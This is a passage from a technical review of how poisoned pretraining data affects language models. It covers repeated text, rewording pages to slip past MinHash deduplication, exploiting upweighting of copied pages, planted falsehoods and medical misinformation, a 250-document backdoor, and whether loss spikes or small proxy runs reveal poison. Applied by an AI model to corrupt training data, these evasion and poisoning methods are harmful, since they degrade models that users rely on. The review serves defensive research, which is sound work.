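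Loss again peaked at a middle number of repeats, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. Even a rise this small can waste a lot of computing power, because loss falls slowly as developers use more of it. The largest model's worst run was only as good as a clean run with two thirds of the computing power. For the smallest model, the waste was about 19%. These estimates of waste are uncertain because they depend on a curve fitted to only six clean runs.

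The number of repeats that did the most harm fell as models grew, from about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for the smallest model to 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for the largest. If the trend continued to 7 billion parameters, the most harm would come from about eight repeats of more than a billion tokens. That is far beyond the tested range, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn that their formula must break down for very large models. But the trend suggests that an attacker would need much more distinct text to do the most harm to a larger model.

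### Duplicates in real web text

Web datasets contain plenty of repetition even without an attacker. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence about wedding design that appeared 61,036 times in C4. The copies add up to about 5 million tokens, or roughly 0.003% of the dataset.

"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on C4 with and without its duplicates. The models trained without duplicates reproduced long passages from their training data about ten times less often. Removing the duplicates did not worsen perplexity on other text, and in the best case lowered it by about 10%. So the ordinary repetition left in C4 mostly caused unwanted memorisation and did little damage to the model's general quality.

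Heavier duplication can do much more damage. Fang and colleagues cut DCLM-Baseline, which still contains many duplicates, to 138 billion tokens in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and random guessing gives a score of about 25%.

| How they chose the text | Average score on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
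| Keep or drop whole groups of duplicates, preserving the repetition | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random, which leaves few duplicates | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each document that had many copies | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Keeping the duplicates lowered the model's score on the 22 tasks by about ten points and left its MMLU score no better than guessing. The last row suggests that heavily copied documents are often good, so the damage came from training on the copies rather than from the text itself. The duplication was extreme, however. Fang and colleagues found that duplicates made up 33% of a version of the dataset built from a small part of the crawl, and 83% of one built from 20 times as many files.

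### Repeating a whole dataset is much safer

Developers who run short of good text often train on the same dataset for several full passes, called epochs. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

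From about 400 training runs, they estimated how much new text n epochs are worth, measured in copies of the original dataset:

value = 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(n − 1)/15))

Under the formula, four epochs on a dataset are worth about as much as 3.7 datasets of new text of the same size, and 16 epochs are worth about 10.5. No number of epochs is worth more than 16 datasets. The formula does not account for repetition making the model worse, but in some runs with very many epochs, such as 44, the loss began to rise partway through training.

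This is consistent with the 2022 experiment. When a developer repeats the whole dataset, each document keeps the same weight relative to the others, and there is usually far too much text to memorise. The four-epoch model had about five distinct tokens per parameter. The sample that Hernandez and colleagues repeated had only one token for every eight parameters, and their model trained on it 100 times and on everything else once. The sample was small enough to memorise and repeated often enough that memorising it lowered the training loss.

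Chudnovsky and colleagues compared repeated text with new text of the same quality, but the only new text a developer has left may be worse. Fang and colleagues found that ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline gave better models than one epoch of a dataset ten times larger and less strictly filtered, but only after they increased weight decay. A 12.6-billion-parameter model trained for ten epochs scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with double that, compared with 0.550 after a single epoch of equally good, mostly new text.

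Developers of open models now tend to remove accidental copies, then repeat good text on purpose. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues avoided using any source or topic more than about four to seven times. In *MobileLLM-R2*, a report on a small model from Meta, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) limited each source to four epochs. The right limit probably varies with the kind of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated mathematical text was nearly as useful as new text, while Wikipedia text became much less useful when used more than twice.

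### 10,000 copies, identical and reworded

Repetition can appeal to an attacker because it gives one short text much more weight in the training data without any new writing. Before deduplication, if someone publishes the same 1,000-token page at 10,000 addresses and every copy passes the other filters, the copies total 10 million tokens, or about 0.00017% of a 6-trillion-token mix.

If an attacker publishes many identical copies of a page, removing exact duplicates leaves only one. Changing a different word in each copy would avoid exact matching, but MinHash would still catch the copies because any two would have a similarity of about 0.98.

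The attacker could instead have a language model reword the page 10,000 times. If any two versions have a similarity of 0.1, MinHash with FineWeb's settings would match them with a probability of 0.000014%. There are about 50 million pairs, so we would expect around seven matches.

| 10,000 planted pages | Pages left, using FineWeb's settings | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1,000 |
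| One word different in each | 1 | 1,000 |
| Reworded, with a similarity of 0.2 | at least 8,200 | at least 8.2 million |
| Reworded, with a similarity of 0.1 | about 9,990 | about 10 million |

Rewording therefore protects nearly all of the planted text, though the attacker still has to publish 10,000 pages. Even small changes can be partly effective. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models memorise a passage almost as well when a few tokens differ between copies, and that such copies can evade a check for long exact matches.

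Some developers also compare documents by meaning. Zhao and colleagues converted each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then removed documents whose lists were too similar. Together with a check for exact copies, this removed 11.6% of their tokens, most of them overlaps between datasets built from Common Crawl. Comparing by meaning might catch many reworded pages, but they didn't test it on planted text.

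### A poor way to make a model worse overall

Even the reworded pages are far too few to do general harm. Hernandez et al. and Chudnovsky et al. found clear damage when repeated text made up 10% of the training tokens. In a mix of 6 trillion tokens, 10% is 600 billion, which is 60,000 times as many as in this example.

Rewording also weakens the mechanism behind the damage. A model can memorise a fixed passage and predict it perfectly, but it can't do that when the wording keeps changing, so sacrificing other abilities to fit the passage reduces the training loss less. An attacker has to choose between identical copies, which deduplication removes, and varied ones, which probably do less harm per token.

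Texts with the same meaning may act more like exact copies when the model is larger. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured how training on a text and training on its translation would each change a model's parameters. The two changes were more alike in more capable models. The researchers couldn't train models large enough to measure the resulting harm directly, so they used exact repeats as a worst case.

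Developers could also restore some of the weight that planted copies lose in deduplication. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a pipeline that keeps one document from each group of near copies, then repeats some documents based on how many copies they had. This makes sense for ordinary web pages, but if a developer treated copying as a sign of quality without checking where the copies came from, an attacker could raise a page's weight by publishing it many times. A cap on repeats would limit the gain. With a cap of seven, a planted 1,000-token page could supply at most 7,000 tokens, however many copies the attacker published.

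## Fluent text that is false

A large model can learn to handle shuffled words and random strings separately from ordinary prose, because they appear in contexts that never occur in good text. A well-written false statement begins like ordinary prose and teaches the model the wrong continuation. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. Extra capacity wouldn't solve this, because the same words precede both the right and wrong answers.

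In an appendix, they describe an idealised large model whose predictions depend only on similar examples in its training data:

probability of an answer = similar examples with that answer / all similar examples

Each example counts in proportion to how closely its context matches the question. If ten sentences match equally well, and nine name Paris as the capital and one names Copenhagen, the model assigns Copenhagen a probability of 10%. A filter improves the prediction only if it keeps a larger share of the true examples than of the false ones. If it keeps half of each, the probabilities don't change.

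### How often Common Crawl contradicts the right answer

Mohri and colleagues argue that actively harmful text of this kind is fairly rare in Common Crawl. As a brief check, they took questions from four subjects in MMLU, searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords, and had the language model GPT-5-mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of pages per question.

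| Subject | Support the answer | Refute it | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least twelve to one. The researchers chose subjects with rare keywords, which made the search easier but may have favoured specialised topics that few people write nonsense about. The ratio could be much worse for popular misconceptions. The pages also date from before 2023, so they contain little AI-generated text.

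In medical genetics, about 92% of the pages that took a side were right. Under the idealised formula, removing half of the false pages and none of the true ones would raise this to 96%, while a filter that kept false pages twice as often as true ones would lower it to 86%. An attacker starting from the same ratio would have to add about nine false pages for every ten true ones to make the number of false pages equal the number of true ones.

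### Medical misinformation at 0.001% of the data

In the best-known experiment with false text, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of the Pile, an open dataset of English text, with generated medical misinformation and trained language models on the result. According to the review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, poisoning 0.001% of the training data increased harmful answers by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

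In a mix of 6 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 60 million tokens, or 60,000 pages of a thousand tokens each. It could be a much larger share of the text about one medical subject. If a subject made up 0.01% of the clean data, for example, the added misinformation would be about 9% of the training text about it.

Because the benchmark scores did not change, a developer who relied on general tests could miss dangerous medical errors. The unchanged scores also mean that the experiment gives no evidence of general harm. The poisoned models got worse at medicine, which the attack targeted, and apparently no worse at anything else the benchmarks measured.

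Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flagged answers that were harmful, so these figures imply that roughly one in five flagged answers was harmless. The method suits medicine because experts have catalogued many of its facts, but most subjects have nothing comparable. The check also screens a model's answers without repairing the model.

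### Measuring knowledge in bits

False text could also make it harder for a model to learn other facts, even if it doesn't contradict them. The best evidence is an experiment with invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models*, where models stored far less useful knowledge when seven eighths of the training text described other people.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured knowledge in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A birth date in their data is one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to specify. A birth city is one of 200, which takes 7.6 bits. A whole biography, not counting the person's name, contains about 47.6 bits. The researchers estimated how much of this a model had stored from its prediction error:

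stored bits = log₂(number of possible values) − loss / ln 2

A model that has learned nothing about a person's birthday has a loss of ln 67,200 on it, and the formula gives zero bits. If the model has narrowed the date to two equally likely options, its loss is ln 2 and the formula gives 15 bits.

Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. In the worst case, adding the junk biographies cut storage at 100 exposures from about 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05. Marking the useful biographies with a special token raised it to about 0.5.

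Everyone in the dataset was invented and no two biographies contradicted each other, so the junk biographies weren't false in any way that affected the models. They did harm by slowing the learning of the useful facts. They didn't use up the models' capacity, because each junk person appeared at most 0.2 times on average and the models learned almost nothing about them.

When the junk instead described only 1,000 people, repeatedly and in different wordings, it did no harm, even though it still made up seven eighths of the training text. A thousand biographies contain so little information that a model can learn them quickly and then predict them well. This suggests that someone who repeats a few falsehoods many times may teach them to a model without making it worse at anything else. An endless supply of different falsehoods, which is closer to what Poison Fountain produces, would be more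 likely to slow learning overall.

### Why other junk did less harm

Mohri and colleagues used a similar proportion of junk, but their larger models seemed able to recover, probably in part because shuffled pages are easier to recognise than useless biographies.

The two experiments also measured different things. Average loss on web pages depends mostly on grammar, common phrases and widely known facts, which appear many times in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li tested recall of facts that appeared only 100 times. A model could fail to recall many such facts with little change in its average loss.

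More training helped in both cases, but commercial developers can't always afford to train much longer, so junk could still worsen a model trained on a fixed budget.

However, seven eighths is a very large share, and Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test smaller ones, so their result can't be used to estimate the effect of 0.1% or 1% fluent junk. It does show that experiments with random strings may underestimate the harm from text that looks like good writing.

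### Getting false text through the filters

For false text to make a model worse overall, it has to pass the developer's filters, and the model has to learn it. The attacker also has to plant enough of it, on enough subjects, to compete with true text, and later training has to leave the errors in place.

The claim that filters often miss fluent false text is the easiest to defend. *Anti-AI in the Wild* showed that public pipelines did little to separate Poison Fountain's errors from good text. Most of the brand claims that Graf and colleagues planted also survived rewriting by a language model.

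These filters remove true and false text at similar rates, so by Mohri and colleagues' formula they do little to change which answer is more common. The main uncertainty is about companies that score pages for factual accuracy. A good scorer could remove a crude falsehood about a well-known subject but might have more trouble with an obscure subject or a subtle programming error.

### When true and false text disagree

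Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what models learn when their training data contains both right and wrong answers to the same question. The main dataset had 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The errors were random in one version of the dataset, while in another, every error in a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

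Krestnikov then added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong one the error generator could have produced, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50% share.

An 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a 59.0% share when the errors in its training data were random, and 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. The second figure fell just below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Larger models trained on more problems showed the same pattern. At 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 56.6% with random errors and 49.3% with a consistent false rule, compared with 99.0% for models trained without errors.

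Training only weakly favours correct answers, and it did not favour them at all in most of the tests where the errors were consistent. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons. When the rule supplied 80%, the model preferred the false answer in 90% of comparisons.

Random errors are less effective because they compete for probability with each other as well as with the correct solution. When each correct solution came with four different random errors, the correct one had 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the data. The 86-million-parameter models trained on equal numbers of correct solutions and random errors also solved more new problems than those trained on the consistent rule (52.8% compared with 35.5%).

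This is a problem for tools such as Poison Fountain, which seems to generate new errors each time. A single false claim repeated across many pages would be easier for a model to learn, but the developer could also search for the recurring phrase.

These experiments used mostly small models, a narrow set of mathematical problems, and at least as many errors as correct answers. An earlier study, *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025), found a similar dependence on frequency with ordinary facts. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters by training them further on statements about 52 facts, such as the capital of France and the fastest animal, and varying the share of false statements. The statements came in many styles, from forum posts to encyclopedia entries.

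When 10% of the training statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. Typically, 25% to 35% of responses matched neither the true nor the false answer. Among the rest, the share of false answers was roughly the same as the share of false statements in training.

The models had learned the true answers in their original training, but when all the new statements were false, their preferences visibly shifted toward the false answers after about 100,000 tokens. However, this text was entirely about the chosen facts, and the models were trained on it last. In an ordinary pretraining run, scattered false pages would have to compete with true ones throughout.

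### Faulty code may not need a majority

Code may be an exception to the rule that models produce whichever version is more common in their training data. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compares real programming errors with their later corrections and checks which version appears in a model's training data. Only the corrected version appeared in 14% of the pairs, and only the faulty one in 7%. The models still tended to generate the faulty version, and were only slightly more likely to generate the correction when it was the only version in the training data.

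*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes a related test in which models completed code at places where programmers had made mistakes. The models were about as likely to write faulty code as correct code, and 44.44% of their errors were identical to the original programmer's mistake.

One explanation is that models learn faulty code more readily than its share of the data suggests. Another is that the code around some bugs may point towards the wrong answer, so a model could make the mistake without ever having seen it. Training models with different amounts of faulty code would separate the two explanations, but neither study did this.

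The results also show that ordinary code contains many errors, and models trained on it can still program. Poison Fountain's code would add to a problem developers already have, and it isn't clear how much of it would be needed to make that problem noticeably worse.

### Effects beyond the planted facts

A model that learns many false facts might also get worse at tasks that don't involve them. Churina and colleagues found some evidence of this. Their poisoned models did worse on a test of commonsense reasoning than models trained for the same length of time without poison, although scores on tests of alignment with human preferences barely changed.

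In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found less general damage. They trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on text containing false capitals and a second copy on the same text with the true capitals. They repeated the comparison with false and true statements about the spleen. The table shows the change in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points.

| Subject of the false statements | Change from the original model | Change from truthful training |
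|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −4.39 | −0.31 |
| The spleen | −8.01 | −0.21 |

Nearly all of the decline also occurred with the truthful copies, so it probably came from training a finished model on narrow material, which can make it forget other things. Without that comparison, a few false facts would seem to have made the model much worse at everything. For capitals, the remaining difference of 0.31 points could easily be due to chance.

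False facts affected decisions that depended on them. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed program picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. But in the game, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

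Overall accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Some of the lost games ended with a city that was neither the true capital nor the planted one, because the models' answers were partly consistent with each. A false fact can therefore cause mistakes that don't resemble it. But these mistakes concerned the capitals of the countries in the poisoned text, so they aren't evidence of a general decline.

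Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts had claimed that police arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them for allegedly lighting fires deliberately. The researchers trained models on data in which 100 passages based on the posts made up 1.76% of the tokens.

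The models then mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with one of 36 after neutral training and three of 36 after training on corrected posts. Most of the questions hadn't mentioned arson. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a developer who searched for that number would have missed more than half of them. The false story also appeared in summaries and briefings, but all of these were about the fires.

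### Covering enough subjects

An attacker would need to plant falsehoods about many subjects to make a model worse in general, and this is the weakest part of the argument. *Facts in Stats* (2025) notes in reviewing earlier work that how well a model recalls a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the capital of the United States might appear a thousand times in Wikipedia and a million times in Common Crawl. Obscure facts may appear on only a few pages.

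Suppose an attacker wants to falsify 10,000 facts and needs as many false pages about each fact as there are true ones. The table compares the total length of the false pages with a clean mix of 6 trillion tokens, assuming that each false page is 1,000 tokens long and contains one falsehood.

| True pages per fact | False pages needed | Tokens needed | Compared with the clean mix |
|---|---|---|---|
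| 10 | 100,000 | 100 million | 0.0017% |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 10 billion | 0.17% |
| 1 million | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 167% |

Falsifying 10,000 obscure facts looks feasible, but few users would ask about them. Doing the same to 10,000 facts that everyone knows would take more text than the whole training set. Putting ten falsehoods on each page would divide every figure by ten, but the attack in the last row would still be infeasible.

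Even 10,000 facts are a tiny part of what a large model can store. The facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contain about 9 bits each. At 2 bits per parameter, 1% of the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model is 140 million bits, or about 15 million such facts. Ten false pages for each would take 150 billion tokens, or 2.5% of the size of the clean mix. This is a rough estimate, but it shows how quickly the amount of false text needed grows when the aim is general harm.

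An attacker might get more from each page by teaching false rules instead of separate facts. In Krestnikov's experiments, one false rule led to wrong answers across a whole type of problem, including problems that weren't in the training data. A wrong rule for a rarely used programming library might spread in the same way. But correct examples are most plentiful for the rules that matter most to general ability, such as those of arithmetic or of popular programming languages, so false versions of those rules would face the most competition.

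Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to create a backdoor. That number can't be used to estimate how many documents it would take to teach a model a falsehood about a familiar subject, because the training data also contains true text about that subject. A similar number might be enough for a subject that hardly anyone has written about, but a falsehood about such a subject affects very few answers.

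### What later training corrects

A falsehood that appears only in one batch of pages early in training may fade before training ends. *Facts in Stats* describes earlier experiments in which researchers inserted made-up facts during pretraining. The models learned a little from each exposure, then gradually forgot it unless the fact came up again.

Tian and Rizoiu found that planted falsehoods can also survive more training. They trained poisoned models further on ordinary text that left out the affected countries, so nothing in it contradicted the false capitals. Afterward, the models gave the false capital for 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. In a real pretraining run, true statements about familiar subjects would keep appearing, so only falsehoods about neglected subjects would go uncontradicted.

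More pretraining doesn't reliably teach a model to distinguish truth from plausibility. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which models first saw examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then judged common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As pretraining went on, the models switched back and forth between following what was true and what sounded true, instead of improving steadily.

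The final training stages may do more to counter false text. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference for a car brand, especially from the larger models. But the tuning wasn't designed to correct that preference, and it may affect false factual claims differently.

A developer who knows which facts are wrong can train the model on the right ones. When Tian and Rizoiu did this, their models again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. Decisions based on the facts didn't always recover. In one set of runs, accuracy in the guessing game was 10.8% after correction, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Clean models that received the same extra training scored 88.4%.

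In those runs, false statements had replaced the true ones in the training text. In a second set of runs, the researchers added false statements alongside the true ones, which is more realistic because someone who publishes false pages on the web can't remove the true pages. After correction, these poisoned models preferred the true capital 98.8% of the time and scored 82.7% in the game. Their results were sometimes better and sometimes worse than those of clean models given the same training.

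## What loss curves and small proxy runs reveal

Developers record the training loss at every step, measure loss on held-out text, and train small models to compare datasets before starting a large run. These checks can catch large amounts of gibberish or repetition, but they are much less likely to catch a small amount of fluent false text.

### Sudden jumps in the loss

A model trains on one batch of text at each step. The loss usually falls gradually, but sometimes it jumps, which developers call a loss spike. They also watch the gradient norm, which measures how strongly each batch pushes the parameters to change. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model, counts a step as a spike if its loss is more than five deviations from the recent median. Most of that model's spikes came in the first 40% of training.

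Bad data can contribute to spikes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, investigates frequent spikes in an even earlier model. Many of the batches where spikes occurred contained long runs of the same short phrase.

The OLMo 2 team then removed every document in which a phrase of 1 to 13 tokens repeated at least 32 times in a row. As a further precaution, their training program ignored any such passages when it calculated the loss. Comparing runs with and without this protection showed that it eliminated many of the jumps in the gradient norm, but not all of them, and didn't stop the norm from slowly rising. OLMo 2 trained much more smoothly than the earlier model, but the team had also changed the initial parameters and several parts of the network, so the filter accounts for only some of the improvement.

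*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of training to passages with very few distinct tokens, such as one token repeated 8,192 times. The developers then removed passages with fewer than 82 distinct tokens. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports unusually large gradient norms in only 0.16% of a run's steps and suggests batches with few distinct tokens as one explanation.

An attacker who published very repetitive text might therefore cause loss spikes in an unprotected training run. But a simple rule can find this kind of text, and many curation pipelines already remove it.

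### A spike is weak evidence of poison

Repeated phrases don't always cause loss spikes. The OLMo 2 team found that the same sequence could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or in one data order but not after reshuffling. Similar sequences also appeared in batches that caused no spike.

Developers often respond to a loss spike by going back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and leaving out the data that seemed to trigger it. *COPUS* (2026) reports that PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022, had roughly 20 spikes during training. Each time, its developers went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch. Even if training then continues smoothly, that doesn't prove the batch caused the spike.

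Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested whether skipping the batch stops loss spikes. They trained small models at deliberately high learning rates, so each step changed the parameters a lot. Skipping the batch and restoring the optimizer (the part of the program that decides how to change the parameters) only delayed the next spike. They conclude that spikes depend on the state of the model or the optimizer as well as on the data.

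Chen and colleagues also studied a slower failure, in which a run looks healthy for most of training and then gets steadily worse. They traced it to growing rounding errors in the model's last layer and prevented it by computing that layer at higher numerical precision. Someone who saw only the loss curve might easily have suspected the training data.

Some ways of handling loss spikes could leave poison in the training data. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, describes a system that cancels the update when a spike occurs and puts the same text back into later batches at random. This makes sense if the text is harmless and the timing was unlucky, but if the text is poisoned, the model could still learn from it later.

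Developers may also have little time to react. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a 375-billion-parameter model, reports that the gradient norm was a useful warning sign only in the last ten steps before a spike.

### Poison that leaves no spike

Fluent false text is unlikely to cause a spike in the loss, because it is easy to predict. Poison Fountain's prose was more predictable than ordinary web text, so a batch containing it might have a slightly lower loss than usual. Repeated documents can also lower the loss. In Mellum2's training, duplicates caused 16 brief dips in each phase, because the copies sat at about the same place in each of 16 blocks of data. A developer looking for planted copies should therefore check for dips as well as spikes.

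*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) carried out many pretraining experiments within a single training run of a 1-billion-parameter model. The run had no significant loss spikes, and its loss closely followed that of the original model. A developer who saw only the loss curve would have had no reason to think that anything was different.

Gibberish spread evenly through the data wouldn't cause a spike either, but it would raise the training loss throughout the run. A model that can only guess among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. If ordinary text has a loss of 2.6, then 1% random tokens would raise the average by:

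0.01 × (10.8 − 2.6) ≈ 0.08

This is a large difference for language models, but the developer would need to know what loss to expect. Training loss depends heavily on the text in the data. OLMo 2 had a higher training loss than its predecessor because the team had changed the data, yet its 7-billion-parameter version scored 62.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 50.7 for the earlier model.

Training loss can also rise within a run while the model improves. In the run that *OPEN-1B* describes, it rose from 2.56 after 150 billion tokens to 2.66 after 250 billion because the mix of data had changed. Over the same period, loss on held-out text fell from 2.65 to 2.61.

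### What held-out loss can and can't detect

Held-out loss is a better test of general harm because every model predicts the same text. It can detect damage that affects many ordinary predictions, such as the decline in copying ability that Hernandez and colleagues found after heavy repetition. It also changes more smoothly than scores on question-answering tests, which is one reason Mohri and colleagues used it as their main measure.

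The held-out text has to be clean. A random sample of a poisoned dataset will contain about the same share of poison as the rest, so a model can lower its loss on that sample by predicting the poison well. Text from trusted sources, or text collected before the suspected attack, avoids this problem.

False statements can do serious damage without visibly changing held-out loss. Suppose poisoning lowers the probability a model gives to a correct answer from 90% to 45%. If the answer is a single token, the loss on it rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, and the average loss on a 1,000-token page containing it rises by about 0.0007. If only one held-out page in a hundred mentions a poisoned fact, the overall loss rises by about 0.000007.

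That is far too small to notice. In one set of small models, described below, identical runs differed by about 400 times that amount. Testing the model on the poisoned facts would show the damage immediately, but the developer would need to know which facts to test. General benchmarks may not show the damage, as the medical misinformation experiment showed.

Researchers often treat held-out loss as a guide to a model's overall abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. But this holds only if the models trained on the same data. Poisoning changes the data, so two models could have the same loss and still differ in what they know.

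### How often small runs pick the better dataset

A proxy run is a small training run that a developer uses to evaluate data before a large one. In the simplest version, the developer trains one small model on each of two datasets and chooses the dataset that gives the better model. This works only if the same dataset would also give the better large model.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 datasets, including C4, FineWeb-Edu and several versions of DCLM-Baseline. For each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models, but stopped the second and third runs of the smaller models early.

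The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether results from small models predicted which dataset would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Predictions from 150-million-parameter models were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training a model of that size takes about 2% of the computing power needed for a 1-billion-parameter model.

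That result is useful for choosing among ordinary datasets, but it is weak evidence that small runs can detect poison. The 25 datasets differed in their sources and in how strictly developers had filtered them. Two copies of one dataset, identical except for 1% junk, would differ much less, so a single pair of small runs might pick the cleaner copy only slightly more often than chance.

### Results that depend on the learning rate

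Small runs can also give the wrong answer because of how a developer sets them up. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. DCLM gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate. The researchers think DCLM's looser deduplication probably favours a lower rate.

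They then used small models to predict how 23 datasets would rank when used to train larger models. They tuned each larger model separately for its dataset, as a commercial developer would. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order. At much lower rates, it was above 0.92.

Wang and colleagues explain this by looking at a single training step. If the step is tiny, its effect on held-out loss depends on whether the training text pushes the parameters in a helpful direction. A larger step can overshoot by an amount that also depends on the data. They therefore recommend training proxy models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

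The advice to train small proxy models at a very low learning rate may be less useful for finding poison. None of the 23 datasets tested contained deliberate poison, and every run made a single pass over its data, so the experiments didn't cover repeated text. A model trained this way presumably also learns fewer rare facts, which makes it harder to tell whether poison has damaged its knowledge of them.

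Lourie and colleagues found that small models are unusually sensitive to their settings. When they tried random combinations of settings, 7.9% came close to the best result for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes a small model on one dataset and reuses the settings on another could mistake poor tuning for bad data. Lourie and colleagues suggest searching hundreds of combinations at small sizes, but they studied changes to models and say comparing datasets probably needs different methods.

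### How many runs it takes to see 1% junk

Even with good settings, two runs on the same data give slightly different results, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens with five different seeds. The standard deviation of the held-out loss was 0.0027. The held-out set was large, at 838 million tokens, so nearly all of this variation came from the seeds.

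A developer can average several runs on each dataset to reduce this seed noise. The number needed is roughly:

runs per dataset = 16 × (seed noise / expected difference in loss)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The 16 comes from the standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is seed noise × √(2/n) with n runs on each dataset. The real difference has to be about 2.8 times this error, and solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

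The expected difference depends on what the poison does. The simplest poison is inert garbage, which does harm only by displacing useful text. Subramanyam and colleagues found roughly this effect for partly random documents. In a run of fixed length, 1% inert garbage has the same effect as training on 1% less text.

Ajroldi and colleagues fitted two formulas for loss, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One has the standard form:

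loss = 1.418 + 208.5/N^0.2807 + 528.7/D^0.2534

The other allows the benefit of more text to depend on the size of the model:

loss = 1.03 + (23,430/N^0.491 + 4,630/D^0.3496)^0.4105

The table applies both to the 50-million-parameter model and rounds the number of runs up to at least one.

| Share of inert junk | Rise in loss, standard formula | Runs per dataset | Rise in loss, second formula | Runs per dataset |
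|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00045 | about 590 | 0.00009 | about 14,000 |
| 1% | 0.0045 | 6 | 0.0009 | about 140 |
| 10% | 0.048 | 1 | 0.0097 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 1 | 0.069 | 1 |

The second formula is probably more accurate for such a small model, because the standard one fits the smallest and largest models poorly. The second also predicted the losses of a larger model much better, with a typical error of 0.0056 compared with 0.0174. But even 0.0056 is larger than the effect of 1% junk, so these numbers are rough.

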